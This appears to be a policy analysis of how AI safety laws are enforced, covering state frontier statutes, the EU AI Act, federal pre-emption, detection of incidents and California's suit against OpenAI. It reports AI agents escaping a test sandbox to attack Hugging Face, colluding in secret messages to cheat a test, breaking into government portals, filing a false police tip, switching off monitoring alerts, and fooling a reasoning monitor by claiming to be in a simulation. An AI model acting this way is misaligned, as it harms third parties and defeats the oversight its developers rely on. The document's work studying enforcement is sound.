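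New York originally planned penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for each later one. The legislature cut these to $1 million and $3 million to bring the law closer to California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Lawyers may still argue about what counts as a later violation. If the attorney general proved five violations in one lawsuit, the maximum could be $13 million, with only the first capped at $1 million. But if a later violation means one committed after a court has already penalised the company, the maximum would be $5 million.

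Each state also requires large developers to file a disclosure statement that identifies their owners and gives contact details for officials. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without one. An agency can impose the daily penalty itself after notice and a hearing, so this is an administrative charge, unlike the others in the table. The rule resembles a licence, but a developer can file in either state without proving that its models are safe.

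New York's law should make vague frameworks somewhat easier to challenge, because a developer has to describe "in detail" how it handles each required subject. The office in the Department of Financial Services can also write regulations and consider additional reporting requirements, so it could fill gaps in the reporting duties without a new statute. California's Office of Emergency Services has no comparable general power under SB 53, where its rulemaking concerns equivalent federal standards.

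Illinois was the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer cannot make payment depend on the result. The auditor must receive all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted documents. It must then report whether the developer "substantially complied" with the law's transparency requirements and describe any material deviations.

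Failing to hire an auditor is a breach, and it would be easy to prove. A critical audit could also help the attorney general find other breaches, though the criticism is not itself a breach. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general. Suppose Larkspur's auditor wrote that staff had skipped two of the tests required by the company's framework. The state would still have to prove those failures in court, and Larkspur could challenge the auditor's account, but prosecutors would know which tests and records to ask about.

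### California's new rules for auditors

California dropped mandatory audits from SB 53, but on 9 September 2026 Governor Newsom signed two laws about auditors. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and, from 1 January 2029, bars unregistered people from conducting covered AI audits, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). A covered audit examines the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. Newsom's executive order moved the registry's opening forward to 2027. SB 813 creates a voluntary higher tier of auditors, called independent verification organizations, which the state will approve for their expertise.

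Mondaq pointed out that neither law requires a developer to commission an audit. The new duties fall on auditors, who may not evaluate their own earlier work or accept an audit if a financial or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. The Government Operations Agency can investigate violations, remove an auditor from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general.

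A voluntary audit could still affect a case against a developer. The auditor must state whether the company followed its internal safety standards and keep the report for at least ten years, which could help a prosecutor prove a breach of the framework. A favourable report could also help the company. Under SB 813, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from an AI model. That phrase has no settled meaning yet, so a cautious company may decide the protection is too uncertain to justify creating a record of its own failures.

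The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both bills because it feared that separate Californian rules would fragment standards still being developed elsewhere. OpenAI supported the bills and again called for mandatory national requirements, Xinhua reported. The association has a point about cost, although SB 813 tries to limit duplication by letting companies reuse audits they commissioned under substantially similar rules.

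### The EU's duties and the Commission's procedure

The AI Act covers companies that put general-purpose models on the European market, wherever they are based. Article 53 requires providers to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on their models, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of their training content. Article 55 also requires providers of models with systemic risk to test them (including with simulated attacks), assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

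The Commission can charge a developer with failing in its duty to mitigate risks, a charge that isn't available under the American frontier laws. If Larkspur's framework promised only light safeguards against hackers and Larkspur provided them, California could not charge it with breaking the framework, but the Commission could argue that the safeguards were too weak. The Commission would then have to show what safeguards would have been adequate, and experts might well disagree about that.

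The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives both sides more definite standards. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to models with systemic risk. Signing is voluntary. A provider that follows the Code can use it to show compliance with the AI Act, while one that doesn't sign must show that its own methods are adequate.

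The Commission can't fine a company simply for breaking the Code, so it must identify a breach of the Act. But the Code turns some of the Act's general terms into steps that an investigator can check. For example, signatories have five days to make an initial report of a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights. If a signatory's most dangerous model were stolen and no one was hurt, the company would have to report the theft to the Commission but generally not to California.

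Suppose the Commission suspects that Larkspur released a model without testing its ability to carry out cyberattacks. It can request documents and information under Article 91, sometimes after an informal dialogue. Under Article 92, the Commission can evaluate the model if the answers don't allow it to assess compliance. It can also do so to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. It may appoint independent experts for the evaluation and request access to the model, including its source code.

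Under Article 93, the Commission can then require Larkspur to comply with its duties, reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If Larkspur offers commitments to reduce the risk instead, the Commission can make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action, which resembles an American settlement.

Before imposing a fine, the Commission has to send Larkspur its preliminary findings and give the company a chance to reply. Much like a notice of violation, these findings set out what the accused has to answer. Article 101 caps the fine at 3 per cent of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage is higher once turnover exceeds €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

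The Commission can also fine a provider that supplies misleading information, refuses access for an evaluation or fails to carry out a required measure. These may be the easiest cases to prove. The Commission can show that a company withheld access to a model, for example, without settling a technical dispute about how dangerous the model is.

Some developers have a defense based on timing, because providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to bring them into compliance. By the beginning of December 2026, the Commission had held its enforcement powers for only four months, so companies had no established line of decisions showing how strictly it would interpret a duty such as adequate mitigation.

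### How a voluntary promise becomes chargeable

A developer can also get into legal trouble over a promise that no safety law required. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* described the executives as endorsing a federal approach that favored self-regulation over government oversight. The accord is voluntary, so a prosecutor cannot charge a company simply for breaking it.

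Consumer protection law works differently because it punishes deception. Suppose Larkspur signs a similar accord and advertises that an external auditor reviews its controls, but it has never hired one. A business customer concerned about security might choose Larkspur's model because of that claim. The Federal Trade Commission or a state attorney general could then charge Larkspur with making a false statement that mattered to its customers, without having to prove that the accord was binding or that the lack of an auditor caused an accident.

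A promise about the future is harder to charge. If Larkspur announced that it would hire an auditor within a year and meant to, the statement was not false just because the company later changed its mind. Investigators would look for internal messages showing that managers never intended to keep the promise, or for advertisements that repeated it after managers had abandoned the plan. Vague language also protects the company, because courts often treat a boast such as "world-class safety" as an opinion that no reasonable customer would rely on. Prosecutors can more easily check a statement that names an auditor and a date.

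The FTC's case against Facebook shows how such a charge can become expensive. The agency accused Facebook of breaking its privacy promises to users, and the company accepted an order in 2012 without paying a penalty. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion to settle allegations that it had violated that order. Many state consumer laws allow penalties for a first offence, so a developer might have to pay even in its first settlement with a state attorney general.

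In California, Larkspur's claim might also breach SB 53. An external audit of the controls that prevent catastrophic risks is part of how a company manages those risks, so a false claim about it could fall under the Act's ban on false statements. The attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million even though Larkspur had no legal duty to hire the auditor. If the advertised audit covered only customer billing, SB 53 would not apply, and the state would have to rely on consumer law.

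### Federal attempts to override state laws

Federal law can displace conflicting state law, a principle called pre-emption. A developer charged under SB 53 could raise it as a defense, and the Act does not apply to the extent that federal law pre-empts it. But according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the main federal attempts to override state AI laws at the end of November 2026 were still an executive order, a policy framework and a proposed agency statement, none of which was a statute. State officials could therefore continue to enforce their laws.

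Congress had already rejected broad pre-emption of state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, and a later attempt to use the annual defense bill also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Trump then signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025, which directed the US attorney general to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband funding.

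An executive order directs federal officials but cannot by itself repeal a state statute. The FTC has tried another approach, voting on 1 July 2026 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement under which federal law would implicitly override state laws, such as Colorado's AI Act, to the extent that they conflict with it. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the agency had no authority to override state law. A policy statement can explain how an agency understands the law, but a judge would still have to decide whether the state and federal laws actually conflict.

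Federal pressure can help undo a state AI law even if no court strikes it down. Elon Musk's company xAI sued Colorado over its AI law, and the United States joined the case against the state. Colorado repealed the law before it took effect and passed a narrower replacement, according to the law firm Akerman, which also cited political pressure. The original law dealt with discrimination by algorithms, so its repeal is little evidence of whether SB 53's requirements for incident reports or frameworks would survive in court.

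A June 2026 discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models. It would also have required large developers to be audited every six months and exposed them to penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Tech Times reported that the federal government would have taken over regulation of the subject covered by the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws.

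The same sponsors' later bill, the FRONTIER Act, is narrower than the executive branch's proposals. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. Those subjects cover most of the violations an attorney general can charge under the state frontier laws. The bill would preserve generally applicable laws, so states could still sue over deception or public nuisance. But they could lose the charges with clear deadlines, which would leave them with charges that require longer arguments about what is unfair or unreasonable.

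That version may not last, because Democrats take control of the House in January 2027. On 19 November Trahan proposed "floor preemption", under which the federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force, Broadband Breakfast reported. Someone would still have to decide which law was more protective. If Congress kept the June draft's 15-day deadline for reporting incidents and its daily penalties, Illinois would have the shorter deadline, at 72 hours, but after four days the maximum federal penalty would exceed Illinois's $3 million maximum for a repeat violation. Unless Congress specified whether to compare the laws duty by duty or as a whole, a developer accused of reporting late could argue that the Illinois rule no longer applied.

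## How does an enforcer find out that a rule was broken?

Most of the evidence that an AI developer broke a safety rule sits on the developer's own computers. Government officials can wait for the company to report itself or rely on people who see part of the evidence, such as auditors, employees, victims and journalists. They can also demand documents, but they usually need to suspect a breach first.

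### What developers have to tell the state

Incident reports work well when the developer knows what happened and the law covers it. Under SB 53 a report must give the incident's date, explain why it qualifies as critical and describe it in plain terms, and the people writing it have the full logs. But officials won't hear about an incident that the company hasn't noticed or that falls outside the Act's four narrow categories. Outsiders can't easily identify unreported incidents either. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymised, aggregated incident information, according to McGuireWoods' *California's First-in-the-Nation Frontier AI Law Sets Reporting and Compliance Requirements*. A researcher who saw a developer's agents attacking a website could not use those figures to check whether the developer had reported it.

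Federal officials have demanded more than the states, but have attached no penalty to their demands. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had misused several government websites. The White House's new Super Intelligence Force responded that AI companies must disclose incidents immediately and that it would not tolerate late reports. It did not explain how it would enforce these demands, according to TVN24's *AI znów poza kontrolą. Model składał wnioski wizowe i fałszywe zgłoszenie zabójstwa*. An official who caught a company hiding an incident would have to charge the company under some other law.

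Large developers send California confidential risk summaries, which could reveal a danger before it causes an incident. But the summaries contain the company's own conclusions, and officials may lack the evidence or expertise to test them. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the AI research and development section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. It found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a survey on model use had problems with its sample size, questions and framing. An official who had read only a summary would probably have missed these weaknesses.

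An independent auditor can ask for the underlying evidence. Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028. However, a breach just after one audit could stay hidden for almost a year, and an auditor who checks only a sample of the records may miss it.

### How the incidents of 2026 came to light

On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending broke into a government portal for Medicare statistics and opened non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the later events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament at a senator's request. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. On 10 September, 83 days after the breach, it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for tips from the public. Staff there opened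 the email the next day, and the prime minister's office heard about it more than a week later.

According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the agent saw aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI's delay and wanted to know why the government's own systems had failed to detect the breach.

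Other victims were no better at noticing. After OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations. The two it could reach had not detected anything, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In July another Claude model sent Philadelphia's police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The police website marked the tip as spam, and officers learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October, according to Anderson's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026). Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026) reported that the police called the delay unacceptable. Many breaches, such as a skipped safety test, have no immediate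 victim to complain.

Outside researchers found some incidents from public records. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) reports failed attempts to hack a US Education Department website and Canada's national archive, found in data from two public web services through which AI agents had sent requests. This method reveals only activity that passed through those services, and it may not identify the developer. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Agents Probed US Education Department and Canadian Archive Sites, Researchers Say* (2026), the attempts resembled earlier activity linked to OpenAI, but Transluce, the research lab that published the findings, did not confidently attribute them to the company.

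Journalists can publicize such findings and press a company to respond. After the New York Times reported on agents' activity on three US government websites, OpenAI confirmed two of the cases and said it was still investigating the third, at the Education Department. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's systems carried out unexpected activity on US govt websites* reports that OpenAI had already notified the agencies. But reporters depend on someone else noticing an incident and agreeing to talk.

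An enforcer can also learn of violations from government testers, though they see only what happens in their own tests. On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute reported that a Claude model had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's exercises, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledged.

The table compares eight incidents. Anthropic's first search missed the January case. Anthropic explained in a later assessment that its staff found the case in August while collecting transcripts for METR. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* also covered the assessment.

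| Incident | Event | Developer's discovery | Disclosure | Channel | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Claude model enters outside systems during a test | January | August | 9 September | Anthropic's review | Anthropic; The Next Web |
| Claude models enter three organisations' systems during tests | From April | 24 July | 27 July to the victims it could reach; 30 July to the public | Anthropic's review | Anthropic |
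| Google's Gemini enters three companies' systems during a test | May | Not stated | September | Press report, then Google's confirmation | InfoCom |
| A Claude model submits 20 visa applications to the US State Department | May and August | Late September | October | Anthropic's notice to the government | TVN24 |
| AI agents try to hack a US Education Department website | 17 June | OpenAI still investigating in late September | 25 September | Outside researchers and the press | Bot Mutiny; Hindustan Times |
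| An OpenAI agent opens non-public files on an Australian health portal | 18 June (19 June in Australia) | By 12 August | 10 September to the agency; 24 September to the public | OpenAI's review | Information Age; Cyprus Mail |
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 16 July | The victim | OpenAI |
| A Claude model sends police a false murder tip | 18 July | Late September | 7 October to the police; 9 October to the public | Anthropic's notice and report | Anderson; Geo News |

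### Why a deadline that runs from discovery rewards weak monitoring

Most of these incidents would probably not count as critical under SB 53, because nobody was hurt. If the law had covered the Australian break-in and given OpenAI 15 days from discovery to report it, a discovery on 12 August would have made the report due on 27 August, and the email of 10 September would have been two weeks late. The 54 days before OpenAI noticed the break-in would not have counted toward the deadline. Anthropic published its three cases within a week of finding them, so it would have met the deadline even though the earliest case dated from April.

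Because the 15-day reporting period begins when a developer discovers an incident, a developer that monitors its models closely has to report sooner and more often. Suppose Larkspur and a rival both have a reportable incident on 1 June. The rival checks its logs every day, finds the incident on 2 June and must report it by 17 June. Larkspur checks twice a year, finds its incident on 1 December and has until 16 December to report it. If Larkspur never checks, it may never have to report anything. Companies have other incentives to monitor their models, such as protecting their customers and their reputation, but the deadline doesn't add to these incentives and may weaken them.

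Counting the reporting deadline from the incident itself could instead discourage developers from looking for old incidents. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts after finding its fourth incident. If the report on every old incident it found had already been overdue, its lawyers might have advised against the search.

Legislators could instead require developers to monitor their models. An enforcer could then charge Larkspur with failing to check its logs, whether or not anything had gone wrong. But if the duty were badly written, a weak monitor might satisfy it. When Anthropic tested its newer monitors on the July cases, those that read a model's written reasoning after the fact would have missed the most worrying case, because the model had written that it was in a simulation and the monitor treated this as true. Monitors that watch and block actions as they happen caught such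 behaviour reliably. A useful rule would therefore require developers to test their monitors against known incidents and keep the results for investigators to check.

The clock could also start when the developer should have known about the incident. American health privacy rules already treat a breach of patient data as discovered on the first day an organisation would have known of it by exercising reasonable diligence. This works well if there was a clear warning. If an automatic alert reached Larkspur's security team on 2 March and nobody read it until 30 March, a court could start the clock on 2 March. Without an alert, the test works less well, because experts would have to argue about when a careful developer would have found the incident among millions of transcripts.

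Both repairs depend on log retention. Anthropic could find a January incident in August only because it still had the transcripts. SB 53's five-year rule for redacted documents does not cover records of what a developer's models did. A company that deleted its test logs after 30 days would leave an investigator little evidence. A retention rule is also easy to enforce, because an investigator can readily check whether the logs exist. Storing logs costs money, and logs of customers' conversations raise privacy concerns, so a legislature could begin with tests and internal agents, where most of the 2026 incidents occurred. Retention is the best place to start, and a lower penalty for old incidents that a company finds and promptly reports would preserve its incentive to search its logs.

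### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI both pledged to admit embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company with access much like an employee's. These evaluators could see breaches that never appear in a formal report. The companies and the evaluators then argued over what the evaluators could publish. According to sources in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, both companies still wanted strict control as of 5 October because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval rights over full reports.

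Anthropic has come closer to keeping its pledge. By 15 October, six METR employees had office space, company hardware and about the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The METR employees cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly question a redaction. Other evaluators have fewer rights; SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, needs approval to publish.

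Embedded evaluators may also lack independence. Anthropic's first named embedded evaluator was Faculty, part of the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* pointed out that Anthropic pays for the work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

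OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo will put six people inside the company for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against their developers. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce, which had exposed incidents on government websites from the outside, will spend six weeks on OpenAI's alignment tests. It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

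In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomed these projects but argued that they give evaluators far less access than employees have. The evaluators cannot read the company's internal chat, and none of the four is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. That second omission matters most to a prosecutor, because failing to follow a framework is one of the main breaches that SB 53 penalizes. METR's agreement with Anthropic does cover the company's practices, but it is voluntary, and a regulator might learn of a breach only by reading METR's published report or demanding its records.

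### Whistleblowers

Employees may know about violations that were never logged, such as a manager's decision to skip a test. SB 53 protects a developer's safety staff when they report to the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company who has authority over them or the power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated the Act, or that a catastrophic risk from its activities poses a specific and substantial danger to the public. The second ground applies even if the company has broken no law. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

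Suppose a tester on Larkspur's safety team tells the attorney general that the company skipped a test its framework required. SB 53 protects her. An engineer on the billing team who made the same report would fall outside SB 53, but California's general whistleblower law would cover him because it protects employees who report a suspected legal violation to the government. If he instead reported a danger that broke no law, he might have no protection. SB 53 also does not protect the tester if she takes her story to a newspaper or an outside evaluator, because neither is on the Act's list of recipients.

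In autumn 2026 OpenAI fired three employees, saying that they had violated its policies on sensitive company information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and that OpenAI disputed this. One of the two wrote that his former colleagues were afraid to speak. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, embedded evaluators will learn less if employees fear being fired for talking to them.

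### Legal demands and the Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

An enforcer can legally demand what people wrote at the time, including messages they never expected an official to read. The Australian emails are an example. CNN's *Rogue OpenAI agents targeted three separate US government websites* had reported only that OpenAI learned of the Australian activity in August. The tabled documents showed that it learned no later than 12 August, and a case about a missed deadline could depend on such a date.

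The FTC confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over risks to consumers. It did not say whether it had found any violations, according to Keith (2026), in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*. After its October demands to OpenAI and Anthropic, it planned to send others to third parties, CBS News reported, citing Axios. A contractor or customer may still have records that a developer has deleted. No complaint or settlement appears to have followed by early December. California, by contrast, sued OpenAI within weeks of issuing its own subpoena.

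Demands are slow, and companies can withhold legally privileged documents. They also reach only what somebody recorded.

### Records of computing use

An enforcer could detect a large training run from records of computing use, even if everyone involved kept quiet. Suppose a chip can perform 10^15 operations per second and achieves 40 per cent of that in practice. A cluster of 30,000 such chips would perform 1.2 × 10^19 operations per second and take about 96 days to reach SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations. If each chip, with its share of the servers and cooling, used 1.4 kilowatts, the cluster would draw about 42 megawatts for more than three months. Chip sales, cloud bills and electricity records would all contain evidence of the run.

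These traces can't prove what the chips were doing, since a company might use the same cluster to answer customers' questions. Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposed a stronger check. Chips would occasionally save a record of the model's weights, and the developer would keep a log of the training. Inspectors could then repeat a small part of the training and see whether the results matched. Inspectors would need to know where the advanced chips are, because a developer could train on unregistered ones, and companies would have to trust inspectors with valuable secrets.

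This kind of verification would suit rules about training. It could expose a company that crossed SB 53's threshold without publishing a framework, or one that ignored an order to stop training. Anthropic supports a "coordinated, verifiable approach" to slowing frontier development, and a limit on training would be hard to verify without some record of computing use.

An enforcer could never learn from computing records that Larkspur had filed its incident report 23 days late, lied about its safeguards or left a required subject out of its framework. The records would not help detect stolen weights either, because a thief can copy a model without training anything. A skipped safety test would be very hard to spot in them, since most tests use far less computing power than training. The agent that entered the Australian portal was doing ordinary research on medical spending, and its computing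 use would have looked much like that of any other agent.

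## What does California's case against OpenAI allege?

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. His 31-page complaint accuses the company of knowingly testing dangerous AI models without adequate safeguards and of misleading the public, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* described it as the first lawsuit by a state over cyberattacks by AI agents. Bonta brought one claim under the Unfair Competition Law and another for public nuisance, which has been in California's Civil Code since 1872.

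### From the July attack to the lawsuit

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could carry out cyberattacks. One was GPT-5.6, and OpenAI described the other only as a more capable, unreleased model, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). On 11 July agents running on these models left the test environment, which OpenAI believed was isolated, and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. About 700 agents took part. An independent review found that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 secret messages about how to cheat on the test, California Political Review reported. OpenAI did not discover its agents' role until a week after the attack ended.

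Bonta's case concerns OpenAI's decisions, because nobody at the company told the agents to attack Hugging Face. He alleges that OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, which he says made the attack "entirely foreseeable."

Other states objected before California sued. The Iowa Attorney General (2026) complained in a letter to OpenAI dated 4 August that the company had run the test without the filters that normally stop its models from attempting high-risk hacking, and had failed to confirm that the environment was isolated. The coalition behind the letter wanted OpenAI to stop such tests until it could show they were safe, and to protect employees who reported wrongdoing, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Fifteen states besides California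 told OpenAI to preserve its records of the attack, according to Myrow's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*. OpenAI could not be fined for ignoring the letter. But a company that deletes records once it can foresee a lawsuit risks court sanctions, and OpenAI would have difficulty arguing that it could not foresee one after 4 August.

Later in August OpenAI published a technical report on the attack, and METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, published independent findings. OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and said it showed that agents could take dangerous actions "that no human directed". The company also admitted that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*. That admission may be the most useful one for the state, because it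 suggests that people inside the company knew of a precaution OpenAI had not taken.

Bonta opened a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena on OpenAI later that month, according to his office, though IBTimes UK dates the subpoena to October. He sued while the Federal Trade Commission and several other states were still investigating.

### The unfair competition claim

The state can win under the Unfair Competition Law by proving that a practice was unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. Unlike a private plaintiff, it does not have to show that anyone lost money or property. A judge would decide the claim, because the California Supreme Court held in 2020 that there is no right to a jury trial under this law, even when the government seeks civil penalties.

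A practice is "unlawful" if it violates some other law. Bonta alleges that OpenAI allowed its agents to enter other people's systems without authorisation, including software repositories, websites and government databases. One obvious choice for the underlying law is the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act, the anti-hacking statute that the nonprofit LASST used in its suit against OpenAI in September. But the main offences in that statute require someone to access a computer knowingly and without permission. OpenAI can reply that its staff did not know what the agents were doing, and the court would then have to decide whose knowledge counts under the statute.

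California courts have not settled on a single test for an "unfair" practice in consumer cases. Some judges weigh the harm a practice causes against its usefulness, while others ask whether it goes against a policy found in a specific law. Under the first approach, Bonta can point to his allegation, reported in TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*, that OpenAI kept testing more powerful models despite evidence that it could not reliably contain them. He also alleges that agents gained administrator-level access to critical parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI can answer that testing for dangerous abilities is useful because a developer that never tested a model's hacking skills would not know what it was about to release. Even if the state accepts this, it only has to show that OpenAI could have run the same tests in a more secure environment.

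The state can prove a "fraudulent" practice by showing that a statement was likely to deceive the public, without proving that anyone believed it or that OpenAI meant to deceive. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experimental tests under strict controls and with constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The assurance of constant oversight is easier to test. A court might treat "strict controls" as an opinion, but whether somebody was watching the agents all the time is a question of fact. OpenAI took a week to discover the attack, which is good evidence that oversight was not constant. The claim depends heavily on the exact words OpenAI used and on whether they covered the kind of test that went wrong.

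The weakest part of the deception case is the claim that customers cared whether OpenAI carefully contained its unreleased models, since people who pay for ChatGPT get the same chatbot either way. A 2002 California Supreme Court decision helps the state, though. It allowed a lawsuit under the same law over Nike's public statements about working conditions in the factories that made its shoes. Those statements were also about how a company made its products, not the products themselves. Nike settled before trial, so the case did not show whether such a claim would succeed.

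Bonta's evidence of foreseeability may also make deception harder to prove. He notes that OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, which helps him show that the company knew the danger. But OpenAI can say that it could hardly have hidden a danger it kept warning about. The state's best response is that OpenAI was open about how dangerous the models were but misleading about how well it controlled them. A passage from the complaint quoted by the Associated Press makes this argument by contrasting the company's promises with models that "conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior".

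### The public nuisance claim

A public nuisance can be something harmful to health or an obstruction to the free use of property. Classic examples are blocked roads and polluted rivers. The nuisance must affect a whole community or a considerable number of people at the same time, and courts require the interference to be substantial and unreasonable. The state must also connect the nuisance to what the defendant did.

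Bonta argues that OpenAI's unsafe testing exposes businesses, public institutions and internet users to harm that outweighs the testing's social value. According to Reuters, he also alleges that OpenAI interfered with Californians' use of their property by disrupting local organisations and services. He warns of future attacks on power grids, hospitals, emergency services and banks. The California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) adds that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's "unsafe experiments".

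Courts disagree about how far nuisance law extends beyond land and water. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld a judgment against three companies that had promoted lead paint for use in homes while knowing it was dangerous. Bonta could likewise argue that OpenAI knowingly created a hazard for many people. But in 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against the drugmaker Johnson & Johnson because it did not want nuisance law to become a general way of regulating products. That decision does not bind California courts, but OpenAI's lawyers will probably cite its reasoning.

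The claim is weakest on who has been harmed so far. The July attack hit one company, and the most serious other incident the state cites involved a health statistics portal in Australia. OpenAI has said that the July attack did not affect customer data or how its products worked, and that its services remained available, according to An ninh Thủ đô's *California kiện OpenAI vì cáo buộc vi phạm an ninh mạng* (2026). The danger to power grids and hospitals is a future one. A court can stop a threatened nuisance before it does any damage, but normally wants evidence that harm is likely, not just conceivable.

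The state's best argument is that the problem has recurred, because a judge has little left to stop if OpenAI lost control of agents once and then fixed the problem. Bonta therefore relies on two later disclosures. In early October, the Associated Press reported, OpenAI disclosed that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring. A month later, the company published research that found more capable models harder to supervise. Both disclosures support the argument that the hazard is continuing and may be growing.

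### The "over 80" losses of control

Bonta alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing. The company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to An ninh Thủ đô's account of the complaint. If so, the state knows of more than 50 incidents only because OpenAI told it.

Bonta's statement on the lawsuit called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". IBTimes UK noted that the figure covers cases OpenAI reported, not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. The incidents may not all resemble the Hugging Face attack, because an agent can escape a developer's control without damaging anything. OpenAI has said that it has not identified another incident as severe as the one at Hugging Face. The state cites the Australian break-in in response.

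A court can generally accept what a company told investigators as evidence against it, so Bonta may not have to prove independently that control was lost. But the number of incidents alone doesn't prove that OpenAI was careless, that anyone was hurt or that the company misled anyone. To treat the incidents as separate violations, the state would need to know what happened in each. According to the Los Angeles Times, Bonta's office said OpenAI had not answered its "detailed questions" about them.

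### The charge of stonewalling

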